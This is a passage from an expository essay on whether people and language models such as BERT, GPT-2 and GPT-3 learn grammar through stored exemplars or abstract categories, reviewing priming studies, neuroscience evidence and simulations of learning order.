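This argument is less convincing. A speaker could notice that *my neighbor's* comes before the same words as *my*, and use one in place of the other. Replacing *my* in *my cat's tail* gives *my neighbor's cat's tail*, which also contains *my*, so the speaker can repeat the replacement indefinitely. However, someone who treats the two as interchangeable is using something like a grammatical category, even if they work out the category from instances each time.

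Adger therefore makes a strong case against analogies between surface forms. An exemplar model could avoid this objection by storing each sentence with its structure, but the stored instances would then contain the abstractions that Ambridge wanted to do without.

*What does a radical exemplar view not predict* raises two further problems. People draw inferences that seem to depend on concepts arranged in a hierarchy, and some categories are much harder to learn than others with the same number of examples. The hierarchy is the bigger problem for exemplar models, since they already explain some differences in learning difficulty through attention, as ALCOVE does for categories with a diagonal boundary.

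### Priming and the brain

Psychologists have also looked for abstract structure in **syntactic priming**, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have recently heard or read. It occurs even when the sentences share no content words. Surface resemblance alone doesn't produce it, since *Susan brought a book to study* doesn't prime sentences like *Susan brought a book to Stella*.

Ambridge explains priming by saying that a sentence activates similar stored sentences, which then come to mind more easily. *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena* lists several findings that this explanation doesn't clearly cover:

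- Rare structures prime more strongly than common ones, although people have fewer stored instances of them.
- Priming is stronger when the sentences share words, but this extra effect fades quickly, while the weaker effect of structure alone lasts.
- Patients with amnesia show priming even though they can't form new conscious memories of sentences.
- Bilingual people show priming from one language to the other, even between languages as different as Korean and English.

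Some of these findings are easier for exemplar models to explain than they look. In ALCOVE, surprising items change the weights more because they cause larger errors, which could explain why rare structures have a stronger effect. The amnesia result counts against exemplars only if exemplars belong to conscious memory, and Ashby and Rosedahl's model stores their influence in connections instead. Priming between languages is the best evidence for abstract structure, because a Korean sentence and an English one have so little else in common.

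Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020), in *Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, add evidence from neuroscience. In one experiment they describe, monkeys sorted pictures that ranged gradually from cat to dog. Most of the neurons recorded in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, responded to specific pictures. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded similarly to different-looking members of one category, and very differently to similar-looking pictures on opposite sides of the boundary between cats and dogs.

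This shows that brains represent categories, but not that they store summaries of them. The category nodes in ALCOVE also respond to whole categories, by adding up similarities to exemplars. Schuler and colleagues make the stronger point that the complete record the radical proposal needs probably doesn't exist, because people attend to only part of what they see and don't retain fine details of speech for long. They also doubt that anyone could compare so many detailed records every time they spoke.

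On machines, they argue that deep learning succeeds by compressing information and learning abstract classes, and doesn't aim to represent individual training items accurately.

### Abstractions made of exemplars

In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) revises his earlier position and agrees with critics that the choice between exemplars and abstractions is a false one. He still holds that people store every sentence they hear, subject to limits of attention and memory. But he now thinks they also re-represent these sentences at several levels of abstraction, as neural networks such as OpenAI's GPT-3 do. He regards traditional categories like "subject" and "verb" as human-readable approximations of the abstractions that people and networks form.

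This differs from the view that people compute abstractions only at retrieval, since the levels could outlast any one use. *Exemplar-learning and schematization in a usage-based account of syntactic acquisition* made a similar proposal earlier, that permanent abstract patterns gradually emerge from retained exemplars. The revised view fits the evidence better than the radical one, but it is harder to refute because it allows for effects of both particular sentences and structure.

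*Abstraction via exemplars* (2023) offers some support from BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The study gave BERT one example of an invented word used as a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and examined how the model generalized the word's use. The paper presents the results as evidence that abstractions can arise from encoding exemplars.

Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, go further and say that language models are themselves theories of how people learn language. Their evidence comes from verbs. English speakers say *someone rolled the ball*, but they say *someone made the man laugh* rather than *someone laughed the man*. Ambridge and Blything had a version of GPT-3 rate both kinds of sentence for many verbs, and its preferences had a correlation of 0.92 with those of adults.

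They also gave a related model three invented verbs, which meant to laugh, fall or disappear in a particular way. In each case, the model favored sentences like *the magician made the rabbit disappear* over ones like *the magician disappeared the rabbit*, with about 75 percent confidence. The test sentences used the new verb in place of *disappear*. The model had no stored sentences containing these verbs, so it must have relied on what it had learned about other words.

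Ambridge and Blything say that language models instantiate exemplar-based theories "only very loosely", in that a model in some sense stores each sentence it trains on and abstracts across sentences to predict the next word better. That description fits almost any system that learns from examples, and it is much weaker than the claim that a model compares new sentences with old ones.

In *Large Language Models*, the linguist Stefan Müller (2025) denies that the models are theories. He imagines a perfect replica of a human brain, which would judge sentences exactly as the students in Ambridge's experiments did. The replica would be a feat of engineering, but it would not help explain the structure of language. He says programmers know what the training code does but not what the trained network does.

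He is right that matching people's judgments doesn't explain them, so the correlation of 0.92 is no evidence that GPT-3 works by exemplars. A replica would still be useful, because researchers could change its experiences and parts in ways they can't with a person. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) take roughly this position in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They see language models as incomplete accounts of language, but also as proof that a system can learn grammar from use.

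### Which comes first in learning

If a network learns individual words first and classes of words later, its abstractions may well come from instances. Linguists have long debated whether children learn in this order. Young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with, which suggests that instances come first. But they also make mistakes like *you can't happy me*, where they apply a general pattern to a word they have presumably never heard used that way.

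Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for the order in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave the beginnings of real sentences, such as one ending in *goes to the*, to 450 copies of the model saved at different points in its training, and recorded the probability each copy assigned to every possible next word. Verbs of giving, like *give* and *sell*, call for recipients, such as *family*, while verbs of motion, like *go* and *walk*, call for places, such as *airport*.

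For each verb, they averaged these probabilities over many sentences. They then compared pairs of verbs by the **Jensen–Shannon divergence**, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are:

D(P, Q) = H( (P + Q)/2 ) − ½ [ H(P) + H(Q) ]

where H is entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. The divergence is 0 if the model makes the same predictions after both verbs. If it is larger between classes than within them, the model has learned something about the classes. If it rises between *give* and *sell*, the model has learned something about the individual verbs.

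Differences between giving and motion verbs appeared about 50 training steps before differences between individual verbs within each class. For two other classes, verbs like *speak* and *meet* and verbs like *spray* and *load*, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences between individual verbs never appeared first, but they did in a simple learner that Jian and Manning built to count the words following each verb. They concluded that GPT-2 small learns by abstraction, contrary to Ambridge's suggestion that language models have enough parameters to work by storing exemplars.

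### How a memorizer can appear to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that the order can't support this conclusion. They simulated learners that had 35 verbs in one class, 36 in another and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Some words tended to follow every verb, some followed only verbs of one class, and some followed only a single verb. The learners estimated each verb's probabilities only from that verb's data, so nothing they learned about *sell* affected their predictions for *give*.

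The simplest learner starts with equal probabilities for all words and moves smoothly towards the correct ones:

estimate = (1 − α) × equal probabilities + α × correct probabilities

where α rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. Suppose there are only four words, *family*, *public*, *airport* and *scene*. Their correct probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after *give*, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 after *sell*, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 after *go*. The divergences are then as follows.

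| Stage of learning, α | *give* and *sell* | *give* and *go* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 0.011 | 0.070 |

From the start, the two classes are about five times as far apart as the two verbs of giving. Houghton and Kapatsinski's test for classes, which follows Jian and Manning's, checks only whether divergences between classes are reliably larger than those within them, so with enough verbs it can detect a class difference even when every divergence is tiny. The test for individual verbs requires the average divergence within classes to exceed 0.01, which in this example doesn't happen until α is nearly 0.6. The class difference is therefore detected before the differences between individual verbs, even though the learner has no classes.

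Houghton and Kapatsinski ran this learner 5,400 times, 50 times for each of 108 artificial languages. Classes came first in 85 percent of runs and individual verbs in 12 percent. In the other 3 percent, the tests didn't detect one or both. The exceptions occurred mostly in languages where verbs of the same class had little in common.

A second learner counts words one at a time and estimates the probability of each word as

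(count + *k*) / (*n* + 1,000*k*)

where *n* is the number of words it has seen after that verb. The constant *k* determines how cautious it is. If the first word it sees after *give* is *family*, a learner with *k* = 0.001 raises the probability of *family* from 0.001 to about 0.5. A learner with *k* = 1 raises it only to 0.002.

| *k* | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
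| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

Changing one number reverses the order, even though the learner remains a pure memorizer. A sensitive learner's early estimates depend on whichever words happen to come first, so its verbs differ at once by chance. A less sensitive learner's estimates change little until evidence accumulates, and the tests pick up the shared pattern first. Jian and Manning's counting learner may thus have differed from GPT-2 small only in sensitivity. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more frequent than others, the order still reversed, but this required a *k* of about 3 to 5.

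Jian and Manning had further evidence, which the simulations don't directly address. During GPT-2 small's training, the probability of *family* rose and fell in similar ways after different verbs of giving. But the smooth memorizer would behave similarly, even though it treats each verb separately. *Family* is common after all these verbs, so its probability would rise after each one.

Houghton and Kapatsinski call their memorizers exemplar models, but these learners lack the main feature of the GCM, which is that similar items influence each other. Given a verb they have never seen, they assign every word the same probability, so they are closer to a lookup table with one entry per verb. This makes the result more damaging, because the order of learning can't rule out even a lookup table, let alone show that a network has abstractions.

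It doesn't show that GPT-2 small is a memorizer either. Houghton and Kapatsinski point to evidence that transformers combine what they have learned about a word with averages over similar words, which would make their predictions cautious in the required way. Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that this pooling isn't in itself evidence of abstraction. But their memorizers can't do it, and a network that uses what it has learned about *sell* to predict what follows *give* is doing more than looking up *give*.

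### Instances and abstractions in the same weights

Their deeper objection is that the distinction between instances and abstractions may have no clear meaning for a network. Learning which words follow *give* also means learning what *give* has in common with *sell*. They cite a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to form past tenses. The same connections held both the regular pattern and the exceptions, with no boundary between the two.

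In the four-word example, the average probabilities for *give* and *sell* are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. One can describe *give* as this average plus a deviation of 0.1 for *family* and −0.1 for *public*, and call the average the abstraction. But if the class also includes *lend*, the average and the deviation both change, although nothing about *give* has changed. So the abstraction can be separated from the deviation only after someone has decided which verbs belong together, and the network's weights need not contain that decision.

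This is a serious problem for the claim that networks only look things up, because that claim requires them to store instances and nothing more general. If the same weights hold both instances and something more general, the claim has no clear basis.

Ashby and Rosedahl's model already raised doubt about whether people consult separate memories, and the objection adds to it. The argument from precedent can still hold as a claim about how people generalize.

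### Tests that could still separate them

Better tests would measure how learning about one item affects others. Researchers could train a copy of a network a little further on sentences in which people sell things *to the dax*, an invented word, and then check its predictions after other verbs. A lookup table would change only its predictions for *sell*. In an exemplar model, the change would spread to other verbs in proportion to their similarity to *sell*. If the network had a single representation for verbs of giving, the change should spread about equally to all of those verbs and to no others. The most informative verbs would be those that belong to the class but otherwise have little in common with *sell*.

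Researchers could also use this to measure what one moment of training adds to the path kernel in Domingos's theorem, without having to decide whether the network's weights contain instances or abstractions.

Another approach is to control the training data. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 experiment in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on sentences where the subject always came right before the verb. The networks then had to choose between *the key to the cabinets is on the table* and *the key to the cabinets are on the table*. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would have worked perfectly in training, but here it would favor *are*. The networks favored *is*, as people do. This rules out both a lookup table and an analogy based on neighboring words. An exemplar model whose measure of similarity reflects sentence structure could still explain the result, but any explanation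 has to include that structure in some form.

Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological Convergence as on-Line Lexical Analogy*, studied how such influence spreads in people. They compared people's preferences between competing past-tense forms, such as *learned* and *learnt*, before and after exposure to a peer's choices. A rule-learning model and a version of the GCM each helped explain the initial preferences, but only the GCM explained how the preferences shifted afterwards. This suggests that people had stored the peer's words and generalized from them.
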